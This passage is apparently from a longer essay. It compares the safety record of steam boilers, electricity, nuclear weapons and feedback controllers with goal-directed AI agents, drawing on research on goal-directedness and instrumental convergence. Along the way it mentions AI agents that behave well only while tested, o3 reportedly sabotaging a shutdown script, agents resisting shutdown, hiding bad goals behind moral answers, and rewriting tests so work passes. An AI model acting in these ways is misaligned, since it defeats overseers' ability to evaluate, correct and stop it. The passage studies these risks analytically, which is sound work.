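These machines needed people for fuel and repairs, which protected people indirectly. A boiler, for example, goes cold if nobody tends it. AI systems also depend on people to run power stations and make chips, but AI agents are useful because nobody has to approve each step. How much of this human control remains will depend partly on how companies choose to deploy agents.

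### Codes, inspectors and insurers

Safety institutions work by making danger expensive or illegal. An insurer that must pay for explosions has a reason to inspect boilers, and an owner who wants cheap insurance has a reason to repair them. If such institutions matter, safety should improve after effective rules and hardly at all after weak ones. The two steamboat laws fit this prediction closely. The comparison with railway locomotives is rougher. Their boilers were mostly uninsured and had very heavy losses, but explosions became noticeably rarer after a federal commission took charge of design and inspection, as Fitch observed.

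The effect of safety rules is harder to see for electricity. The National Electrical Code came out in 1897, but the rate of deaths from electric shock didn't fall substantially for another half-century. The code was mainly about fire, though, and the number of electrical devices was growing enormously, so the rules may well have prevented many deaths.

Liability was a weaker safeguard than inspection. The 1838 steamboat law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. But few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. An AI developer that caused a civilisation-wide catastrophe would be in much the same position. Insurers would struggle too. Fitch thought that nobody could estimate the risk of a boiler catastrophe any better than that of an earthquake, and that the wisest course was to provide the best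 possible inspection.

A lack of goals may also have made inspections of past technologies more reliable. Iron behaves the same way under a given pressure whether or not an inspector is present. An AI agent that could recognise a test might behave well until the test ended, if doing so served its goals. Inspectors would then need evidence that it would behave the same way in ordinary use.

Steamboat inspectors faced some deliberate resistance, because owners and crews had reasons to defeat the safety devices. That is why the 1852 law let inspectors put a valve out of the crew's control. Institutions can therefore cope with opponents that have goals, at least when they are people whom the inspectors can understand and punish.

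### Nuclear weapons have no goals either

Having no goals is not enough to make a technology safe when it can do great harm. A nuclear warhead has no goals and can't decide to launch itself, yet a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Nuclear-armed states have spent decades building chains of command, electronic locks and early-warning systems to prevent unauthorised or mistaken use. They have also relied on treaties and the threat of retaliation.

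Someone defending the objection could answer that nuclear weapons are dangerous because of the people who control them, and people have goals. This is a fair point about war, and it is a reason to worry about adding another kind of agent. But a technology can be dangerous without having goals of its own. Nuclear weapons are also not a general-purpose technology, so they can't show that a lack of goals did nothing to make electricity safe.

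Nuclear weapons are dangerous even when nobody intends an attack. In January 1961 an American bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. His decision is evidence that human operators can make a technology safer, but a different officer might have reported an attack.

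Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of getting through those 77 years without one would have been 46%. At 2% a year it would have been 21%, and at 5% about 2%. The record makes a very high yearly risk unlikely, but we can't tell from it whether the safeguards were good or only moderately good and helped by some luck.

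### Luck, and who is left to look back

Luck is harder to judge when only survivors can examine the past. A survey of living sailors would find that none of them had ever drowned, however dangerous the sea was. Similarly, any historian will find that humanity has survived so far, because extinction would have left no historians. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use the term "anthropic shadow" for the way it can hide past risks of extinction.

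Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of surviving a dangerous technology and a 90% chance of surviving a safe one. Survival would ordinarily be nine-to-one evidence that the technology was safe. But anyone who can do this calculation has survived in either case, so some philosophers conclude that survival is no evidence at all. Others reply with John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

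That dispute matters less than it might seem for steam and electricity, because selection hides only disasters that leave few or no observers. Historians would have recorded an explosion that killed 50,000 people. If accidents with these technologies had come close to destroying civilisation, there should be records of enormous disasters and narrow escapes, and there aren't. There are records of narrow escapes with nuclear weapons. But many people would probably survive a nuclear war, so the absence of one since 1945 is still some evidence about the risk.

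### Which explanations survive

| Explanation | Steam boilers | Electricity | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling on harm | Strong | Strong for accidents | Absent | Doubtful for systems with wide access |
| Failures stay local | Strong, except for carbon dioxide | Mixed, because grid failures spread | Absent in a large war | Weak where many users share a model |
| Slow spread and learning | Learning strong, spread often fast | Plausible | Weak; the Soviet bomb came four years after the American one | Disputed |
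| Human operators | Mixed | Weak | Important | Depends on deployment |
| Codes, inspection, insurance and liability | Strong for inspection after 1852, weak for liability | Plausible, but slow | Essential for military controls and treaties; insurance irrelevant | Possible, but harder if systems can recognise tests |
| Luck | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Plausibly important | No basis for confidence |
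| No goals | Present | Present | Present, but not sufficient | Absent in AI agents |

Accidents with boilers and electrical equipment never threatened civilisation, and the best explanation is that they could do only limited harm. Learning and inspection better explain why these machines became so much less deadly, and the two explanations are compatible. It also helped that the harm was local, though this helped less once people connected their machines into networks. Luck seems unnecessary to explain the safety record of steam, but hard to rule out for nuclear weapons.

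Some past technologies could do only limited damage, which weakens the strong form of the objection, that they avoided catastrophe because they had no goals. Even a boiler with goals could have released only the steam it held. Electricity is a harder case. Shocks and fires are small partly because they happen separately, but an intelligent opponent in control of a whole grid could shut off hospitals, water pumps and heating together and keep them off. The harm from electricity and computing may therefore have been limited partly because nothing in those systems was trying to cause it.

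## What counts as having a goal

If a thermostat has a goal because it holds a room at 20 degrees, then homes have contained goal-directed machines for about a century. If having a goal requires conscious desire, perhaps no AI system has one. The objection that past technologies were safe because they had no goals needs a definition of "goal" between these two, and the same definition has to apply to both AI and electricity.

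### Purpose as feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, which defined purpose without mentioning minds. They called behaviour purposeful if one could interpret it as directed at some final condition. They thought this generally required negative feedback, in which a system detects how far it is from that condition and acts to close the gap. A torpedo that steers towards its target has a purpose in this sense, but a clock does not, even though somebody built it for a purpose. The clock runs the same way whether or not it shows the right time.

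They also distinguished systems that predict from systems that only react. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is about to be. The distinction was useful, but the definition still covers everything from a thermostat to a person, and we can't use it to identify which of these might interfere when people try to correct a mistake.

### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener discussed the dangers of machines with purposes in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), a lecture he gave in December 1959 and published in *Science* the following May. He attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone put it in, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener replied that nineteenth-century machines had supplied only power, while the new ones did some thinking and communicating,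 so people couldn't apply to them assumptions "which seemed axiomatic a generation ago". This is an early version of the argument that the safety record of older technologies doesn't apply to AI.

Wiener's main evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM. It studied past games, changed how much weight it gave to features such as the number of pieces, and could beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours. Samuel gave the time as 8 or 10 hours and said the program started with the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter.

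Wiener worried more about machines' speed and badly described purposes than about rebellion. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with the unsaleable bottles it made before the owner realised that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games might win on points but sacrifice the nation's survival if the scoring didn't match what the country wanted. When people can't intervene in time, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

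Samuel replied in *Science* that September that "a machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer has specified. He did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that in 1952 Wiener himself had thought machines threatened people only by embodying human stupidity, not through any independent will.

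Samuel was right about where the checkers program's goal came from, but this doesn't answer the example of the bottle factory, which could ruin its owner without having a will. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are close to what Wiener feared, which was that a machine would take steps that follow from an instruction but that the person giving it did not foresee.

Samuel also assumed that a programmer had written the rules leading from the main goal to the smaller ones. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of text, and nobody writes such rules. According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), the old belief that algorithms can only produce what people build into them is increasingly out of date. The paper cites AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and played better as its developers removed human input. Samuel's optimism about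 computers had held up well by 1981, but the computers of that time barely pursued goals, so their record, like electricity's, provides little evidence about systems that do.

### Goals as predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the circuits, but it is far easier to assume that the program is trying to win and ask what a good player would do. Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. On this view, having a goal is a matter of degree, and a program can have one whether or not it feels anything.

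*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure. Its simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a short corridor. Cheese is at the left or right end with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is before moving. The hypothesis is that the mouse wants the cheese, so getting it is worth +1 and missing it −1.

They first work out what a cheese-seeking mouse would do at every possible level of competence. For each level, they choose the most random behaviour that would achieve that average payoff, so that the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence. For this mouse the result is:

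P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β represents how reliably the mouse acts on its goal. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. The next step is to find the β that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and to compare this prediction with a blind guess:

goal-directedness = average of ln P(the move it made) − ln(1/2)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a longer task, we add the results for all the decisions and replace 1/2 with 1 divided by the number of available moves.

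Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is then ln 2, because e^β is 2, e^−β is 0.5, and 2 / (2 + 0.5) is 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A blind guess gets −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

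The score measures how much evidence a system's behaviour provides that it has a goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score for reaching it fell, because an agent is more likely to hit a large target by luck. More decisions provide more evidence, so a thermostat that made 24 on-or-off decisions in a day, choosing the only correct option each time, would score 24 × 0.69, or about 16.6. That is far higher than the perfect mouse's score, but it doesn't make the thermostat more dangerous. A high score shows that a system is pursuing something, but it is not much help in predicting how the system would respond to being stopped.

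The result also depends on which goal the researcher tests. MacDermott and colleagues admit that any system that always responds to a situation in the same way counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, which is true but useless. A system may also score misleadingly low if it is pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In their example, a mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger, and all three goals may predict the same moves. In a corridor without cheese, a mouse searching for it looks the same as one wandering about. If there are two mice, one might move away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Calculating what each mouse should do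 given the other's reasoning also soon becomes impractical. They conclude that a score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system.

Dennett could accept much of this, because he already treats a goal as part of a useful description. But a useful description still leads to predictions that can fail. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves give the example of a language model that tries to stop anyone from getting administrator access to its server. If that description is right, then whatever philosophers decide about goals, an administrator who tries to log in will have trouble.

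### What language models do with their goals

Failing at a task doesn't show that a system lacks a goal, since it may simply lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full effort − random result)

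For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres on average, the model's measured skills should give 19, and it achieves 17. Its score is 2 / 4, or 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were noisy, so a good estimate required several. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. The best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full effort. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

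All of those models are now old, and the experiment tested only the goals in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained the models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. A model that seems lazy might therefore be pursuing some other goal quite well.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the route, it fetched the key and reached its destination in every trial. The researchers also used programs that read the model's internal activity to recover a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was about to make. The model's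 choices broadly fitted this map but got worse as the grids became larger and more cluttered.

The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another set of grids, two equally short routes led to the destination, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key about two-thirds of the time and reached the destination in 71.4% of trials, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. Perhaps it had learned from its training text that keys are worth having. This behaviour can be described as a small goal that nobody assigned or as a bad habit, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

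### A ladder of goals

These accounts and experiments suggest five increasingly demanding things that people might mean by "having a goal".

| | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Holds a set point** | Yes | Not part of its task | Yes, if someone assigns one |
| **Plans with a model of the world** | No | Yes, but only of the board | Yes, less reliably on harder problems |
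| **Chooses its own subgoals** | No | Yes, within the game | Yes |
| **Pursues open-ended aims** | No | No, the game ends | Yes, if someone assigns one |
| **Resists interference** | Only with the temperature | No | Sometimes, in tests |

A goal is open-ended if more effort or resources would always help to achieve it. Making as much money as possible is open-ended, but keeping a room at 20 degrees is not, because a room already at that temperature needs no more heating. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the final goals of AI systems, and the systems choose only the steps towards those goals. This limits the systems less than it might seem, because a person can easily give them an open-ended goal.

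Chai and Railton would object to ranking systems on a single scale. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, learning from feedback and acting without outside control, and argue that each system has its own profile. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and a sponge larva can swim towards light, and neither is simply a lesser version of the other. A system can also have a capacity high on such a scale while lacking a lower one. For example, a computer virus that switches off antivirus software resists interference without planning anything.

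Even a thermostat resists one kind of interference. If someone opens a window, it turns up the heating. But it doesn't stop anyone from turning down the dial, because it measures only the temperature. An agent with a model of the world can represent its own off switch, and might treat a person reaching for it as another disturbance to counteract. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script that was about to shut it down. The model may only have been trying to finish its task. That explanation is less sinister than a wish to survive, but it is hardly reassuring, because almost every agent has a task to finish and so could have the same reason to resist shutdown.

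It is easy to change the meaning of "goal" partway through the objection. Past technologies had no goals only if thermostats and chess programs don't count, so the word has to refer to a higher rung of the ladder. There is good evidence that current AI agents plan and choose subgoals. But Carlsmith's contrast between active and passive damage requires more than that, because it concerns systems that would interfere with a clean-up. There is much less evidence about whether agents would do this, so the objection depends heavily on whether there are general reasons to expect it.

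### Why different agents might want the same things

Instrumental convergence is the main reason for expecting this. Some means are useful for many different ends. An agent managing a hospital's supplies and an agent trading shares have little in common, but both would benefit from more computing power and wider access to accounts, and neither can do its job after somebody switches it off. An agent that plans with a good enough model of the world can work this out for itself, and will probably try to acquire these means unless something else in its goals counts against doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore expected many intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals.

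In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. Suppose an agent must either shut down for good or enter a room and stay in whichever of two places it prefers. It could rank these three final states in six ways. Shutting down comes first in only two of the rankings, so most possible preferences favour staying on. If the room had nine places, shutting down would come first in only a tenth of the rankings.

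Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose one choice leads to all the possible futures that another does, apart from a change of labels, plus others. Then at least as many arrangements of rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. They define power as how well an agent can expect to do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. Being shut down leaves an agent with almost no options, so the best plan for most goals avoids it. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at everyone else's expense.

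### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged this reasoning in two papers. One of them, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), argues that the mathematical models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The models also leave out the designers. A proof that most conceivable goals would be dangerous shows that designers must use some judgement, which nobody doubts, but not how often they would fail.

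In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. The third, which Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people get what they want, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they knew they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad finds that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish the third claim.

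One particularly good argument against Turner's theorem comes from Thorstad, who imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world in the example, so by the theorem's counting, most agents should enter it. If they would, people have an easy way to contain dangerous AI. If they wouldn't, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland's options are all much the same, then counting options is a poor way to predict what agents do.

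The other argument is that nobody picks an agent's values at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that she was lucky to avoid one. Upbringing made the person decent, and training might do the same for an AI system. As some evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

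A defender of instrumental convergence can give up the theorem and still have most of the same worries. Thorstad asks for proof that a wide range of agents would seek catastrophic power, but Carlsmith's argument requires only that some badly designed agents seek power over people, and that the problem then grows. If companies deploy millions of agents, even rare failures will happen. GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can identify what people consider right. A model that secretly planned to infect everyone would have good reason to give the same answer. Thorstad accepts that agents with bad goals might hide them, and in the 2024 paper distinguishes understanding morality from being moved by it.

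More importantly, the contrast between AI and electricity doesn't depend on the third claim. An agent that hid its mistakes, or kept itself running until it had finished a task, would be harder to correct than a faulty boiler, even if it didn't seek power over people. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues argue that agents would avoid shutdown, when they should be arguing that agents would pursue catastrophic power. But avoiding shutdown is enough to distinguish such agents from past technologies.

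This reply doesn't by itself establish a risk of catastrophe, though. An agent that resists shutdown for ten minutes to finish a spreadsheet is a nuisance, and getting from there to a civilisation-wide catastrophe takes further steps, including enough ability to outmanoeuvre people. Experiments are also needed to find out what values training produces. Instrumental convergence is a reason to expect interference from agents that plan well and care about little besides their task, but it doesn't show how many such agents developers will build.

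### Whether the machine has the goal

In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, and that it is tied to whom they hold responsible. They think others in these disputes are mistaken to look for the goal inside the machine. On this view, it makes no sense to call AI systems "increasingly agentic" as if agency were a measurable substance. They cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent and others, talking to the same kind of chatbot, did not.

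They also suspect that companies have a motive for describing AI systems as agents. If people believe that a system acted on its own, they may blame it when something goes wrong, instead of the company that sold it. Under Samuel's claim that the only intentions were the programmer's, there was still a person to blame.

This explains well how people assign responsibility, but it seems incomplete as an account of danger. A program can delete a hospital's records whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. People's attitudes matter to safety mostly because they affect what people let the program do.

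A more modest version of the view is easier to accept. The same language model may only describe a plan in a chat window but carry it out when someone adds tools and permissions, so the whole arrangement, including the person who set it up, pursues the goal. Everitt and colleagues tested models with very little software around them, and Arghal and colleagues tested one that could only move around a grid. A company that measured a model's goal-directedness in this way before release would have to measure it again when customers connected it to new tools.

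## Automatic controllers: machines that pursue a set point

A set point is the value an automatic controller is built to maintain, such as 20 degrees for a room. Maintaining one is the most basic kind of goal. In the third century BCE, Ctesibius of Alexandria built a water clock with a float valve like the one in a modern toilet. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, notes that people often consider it the first feedback mechanism. By the end of the eighteenth century, millers were using one device to keep windmills facing the wind and another, the lift tenter, to regulate the gap between the grindstones. Bennett (1993), in *Development of the PID controller*, recounts that James Watt adapted the lift tenter to control the speed of steam engines.

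Many steam engines had a small goal-directed machine, called a governor, bolted to them, even though steam is a standard example of a technology without goals. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to *Feedback Control*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides.

### Watt's governor

An engine with a fixed steam supply speeds up when its load falls, for example when a mill disconnects some of its looms. Watt's governor, which the University of Illinois dates to 1788, corrects this with two heavy balls on hinged arms that spin with the engine:

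1. The engine speeds up, so the balls spin faster.
2. The balls swing outwards and raise the arms.
3. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve.
4. The engine gets less steam and slows down, the balls drop back, and the valve opens again.

This is a feedback loop, because the engine's speed controls the steam that produces the speed. Nobody has to watch the engine or approve each movement of the valve.

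The correction is slightly too small, however. The valve stays partly closed only while the balls stay partly raised, and this requires the engine to keep running a little fast. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, a paper of 1868, gave the size of the error for governors of this general kind:

final speed = V + (P − R) / F

V is the intended speed, P the driving power, R the resistance, and F how strongly the governor responds to each unit of excess speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 revolutions per minute and P exceeds R by 20 units. If F is 5, the engine settles at 104. If F is 20, it settles at 101. Maxwell thought a device that lets the engine settle away from its intended speed should be called a "moderator". A true governor would keep tightening a brake as long as the engine ran too fast, bringing it back to exactly 100.

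### When a stronger governor is worse

Maxwell showed that making a governor too strong can make an engine's speed unstable, even though his formula suggests making it as strong as possible. After a disturbance, the error in the speed can shrink steadily, grow steadily, or swing back and forth in swings that shrink or grow. Only the two cases in which the error shrinks are acceptable. As an engineer strengthens the governor, disturbances at first die away faster, but past some limit they turn into a jerking motion that grows until the governor's parts can move no further. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable strength, and when it was turned up too far, it began a "dancing motion" while the main shaft jerked.

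The moving parts are heavy and take time to respond, so a strong correction is still acting after the error has gone. For Jenkin's governor, Maxwell found that the swings die out only if

(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the engine, B the inertia of the governor's moving piece, Y the friction on that piece, and G how hard the piece brakes the engine as it moves. If M, B, F and Y all equal 1, G must be below 2. If Y falls to 0.5, G must be below 0.75. Maxwell therefore recommended adding friction by hanging a weight from the governor in a thick liquid.

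Maxwell could not find the complete condition for stability in more complicated machines. Edward Routh found a general test in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895. By 1876, engineers had used governors for nearly ninety years without a general way to calculate whether one would be stable. They could rely on trial and error partly because an unstable governor was easy to spot and could move only one valve or brake.

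### The three-term controller

Most modern controllers use three kinds of correction together. The error e is the set point minus the measured value, and the controller's output u is

u(t) = Kp·e(t) + Ki·∫e(s) ds + Kd·e′(t)

where the integral runs from the moment the controller starts up to time t. The constants Kp, Ki and Kd set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms, which give PID control its name.

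The proportional term responds to the present error, as Watt's governor does. Suppose it is 0 degrees outside, the set point is 20, and each unit of heating keeps a room one degree warmer than the outdoors. If Kp is 4 and the other terms are zero, the room settles at 16 degrees, because an error of 4 degrees produces the 16 units of heating needed to keep it there.

The integral term adds up past errors. While the room is too cold, the sum keeps growing, so the heating keeps increasing until the error reaches zero. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. If the room is warming quickly, this term reduces the heating before the temperature reaches 20, which limits the overshoot. It also reacts to meaningless jitter in the thermometer. Åström's *Process Control* lists instability and feeding sensor noise into the system as feedback's two major drawbacks.

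The formula uses only one measured number and its history, so it has no term for the room's owner or the switch on the wall.

### Corrections that arrive too late

Delay can make even a very simple controller unstable. Someone using a shower with a long pipe turns the tap, feels no change, turns it further, and gets scalded. The simplest equation for this is

x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ)

where x is the error, k is the strength of the correction, and τ is the delay. The controller reduces the error at a rate that depends on what the error was τ seconds ago. With no delay, the error simply dies away.

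To find how long the delay can be before the swings start to grow, we try x(t) = cos(ωt), a swing of constant size. The left side of the equation becomes −ω·sin(ωt) and the right side becomes −k·cos(ωt − ωτ). Shifting a cosine by a quarter of a cycle turns it into a sine, so the two sides match when ω = k and ωτ = π/2. The limit is therefore k·τ = π/2, or about 1.57, with swings dying out below it and growing above it.

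If k is 1 per second, a delay of 1.6 seconds is slightly too long. Each full swing lasts about 6.4 seconds and is about 5% larger than the one before, so the error doubles roughly every minute and a half. The error grows even though no part has broken, because each correction suits the error of 1.6 seconds earlier. Halving k would raise the permissible delay to about 3.1 seconds, but the controller would correct ordinary errors more slowly. Wiener's bottle factory has a similar problem, with a delay of six months.

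### How widely people use them

Li, Ang and Chong's *Patents, software and hardware for PID control* (2006) traces the three-term (PID) controller largely to Elmer Sperry's automatic pilot for ships, around 1910, and estimates that more than 90% of practical control systems use it. In 2002 the manufacturer Honeywell reported on more than 11,000 controllers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills. The share using PID control was 97% according to the University of South Australia and 98% according to Bernhardsson and Åström's *Control System Design*, which also describes a standard plant control system as having 500 to 10,000 feedback loops, all run from one control room.

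Power grids depend on the same principle. When customers draw more electricity than power stations are supplying, the generators slow down slightly, and governors let more steam or water into the turbines. Like Watt's governor, these governors leave a small error in speed, which slower controllers then remove. Electricity's safety record therefore includes many machines that pursue set points. Many of them also have considerable autonomy, since no operator could approve each adjustment in thousands of loops. According to a textbook from Pearson, many engineers call control a "hidden technology" because it is essential to so many devices but mostly out of sight.

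### Limits, interlocks and permitted failure rates

Engineers expect controllers to fail, so they add safeguards. The simplest is a bounded actuator, which is a valve, motor or other moving part that can go only so far or so fast, whatever the controller commands. An interlock blocks a dangerous action, for example by keeping a washing machine's door locked while the drum turns. A trip shuts equipment down when a measurement passes a safe limit. The British safety regulator HSE wants such protection to be independent enough of the ordinary controller that one fault does not disable both. It also says that a trip should not normally reset itself.

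Manual override is the least reliable of these safeguards, at least on the figures that HSE accepts. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms and training may reduce this to one in a hundred.

The international standard IEC 61508, first published in 1998, sets four safety integrity levels for electronic safety functions. Companies choose a level by comparing the risk of the equipment with the risk they can accept. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the permitted rates of dangerous failure for functions that operate continuously or at least once a year:

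| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, while some industries consider that level unrealistic and don't use it. For a safety function that operates less than once a year, the standard instead limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. At SIL 3 that chance must be below one in a thousand, a tenth of HSE's best-case figure for a human operator.

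These rates don't cover every kind of failure. Engineers can estimate how often parts will fail from wear, but a design mistake is present from the start and causes no trouble until certain conditions arise. So higher levels also require stricter methods of design, programming and checking.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years and concluded in its official report, *In-flight upset* (2011), that the aircraft's flight control computers had responded to a danger that did not exist.

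The computers were designed to prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Three units measured this angle. One of them began sending brief false readings of 50.6 degrees, when the true angle was about 2 degrees. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took over, but his control stick commands still passed through the computers before reaching the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose.

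The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2 instead of taking the middle of all three, because two of the sensors sat close together and could both give misleading readings if the aircraft slipped sideways. When unit 1 or 2 disagreed strongly with the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next pair of readings without comparing all three. This worked for a single false reading. On Flight 72, a second false reading was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, so the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26.

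Two protective functions then moved the elevators by 4 and 6 degrees, the most that each could command. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but the ATSB found that this would have had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less violently, and the captain's stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

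Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. In December 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 used it 28 seconds after the same fault appeared, and their aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus then redesigned how the computers processed the angle. It also reviewed how they handled other measurements and added the lesson about false data to its guidance for designers (ATSB, 2011). Nobody found out exactly what triggered the fault in the unit.

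This was the only such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which would fall within SIL 3. However, aircraft have their own certification rules, and one event gives only a rough estimate. The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely because the functions had limited authority and neither would realistically have pushed the nose down while the aircraft was close to the ground. Such limits are not always enough, as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed.

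### What AI agents share with controllers

Automatic controllers are a counterexample to the claim that only machines without goals have been safe. They also count against the strong form of the objection, because having a goal often made the machine safer. For example, a steam engine that suddenly lost its load could spin fast enough to burst its flywheel, and a governor helped prevent this.

But a controller's goal is very narrow. The designer fixes what it measures and how it responds, even if a user can change the set point. AI agents are mostly not limited in this way. Their users give them a new goal in ordinary language for each task, and training can leave them with unintended tendencies, such as collecting useless keys.

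A simple controller also pursues one measured variable. An AI agent can have a similarly narrow goal, such as making a program pass a set of tests, but this is less reassuring in an agent. A governor can affect the engine's speed only through a valve or brake, whereas an agent with access to the test files might rewrite the tests so that the program passes. The controller's goal is safe largely because the controller has few ways to pursue it, so an agent's permissions matter at least as much as how narrow its goal is.

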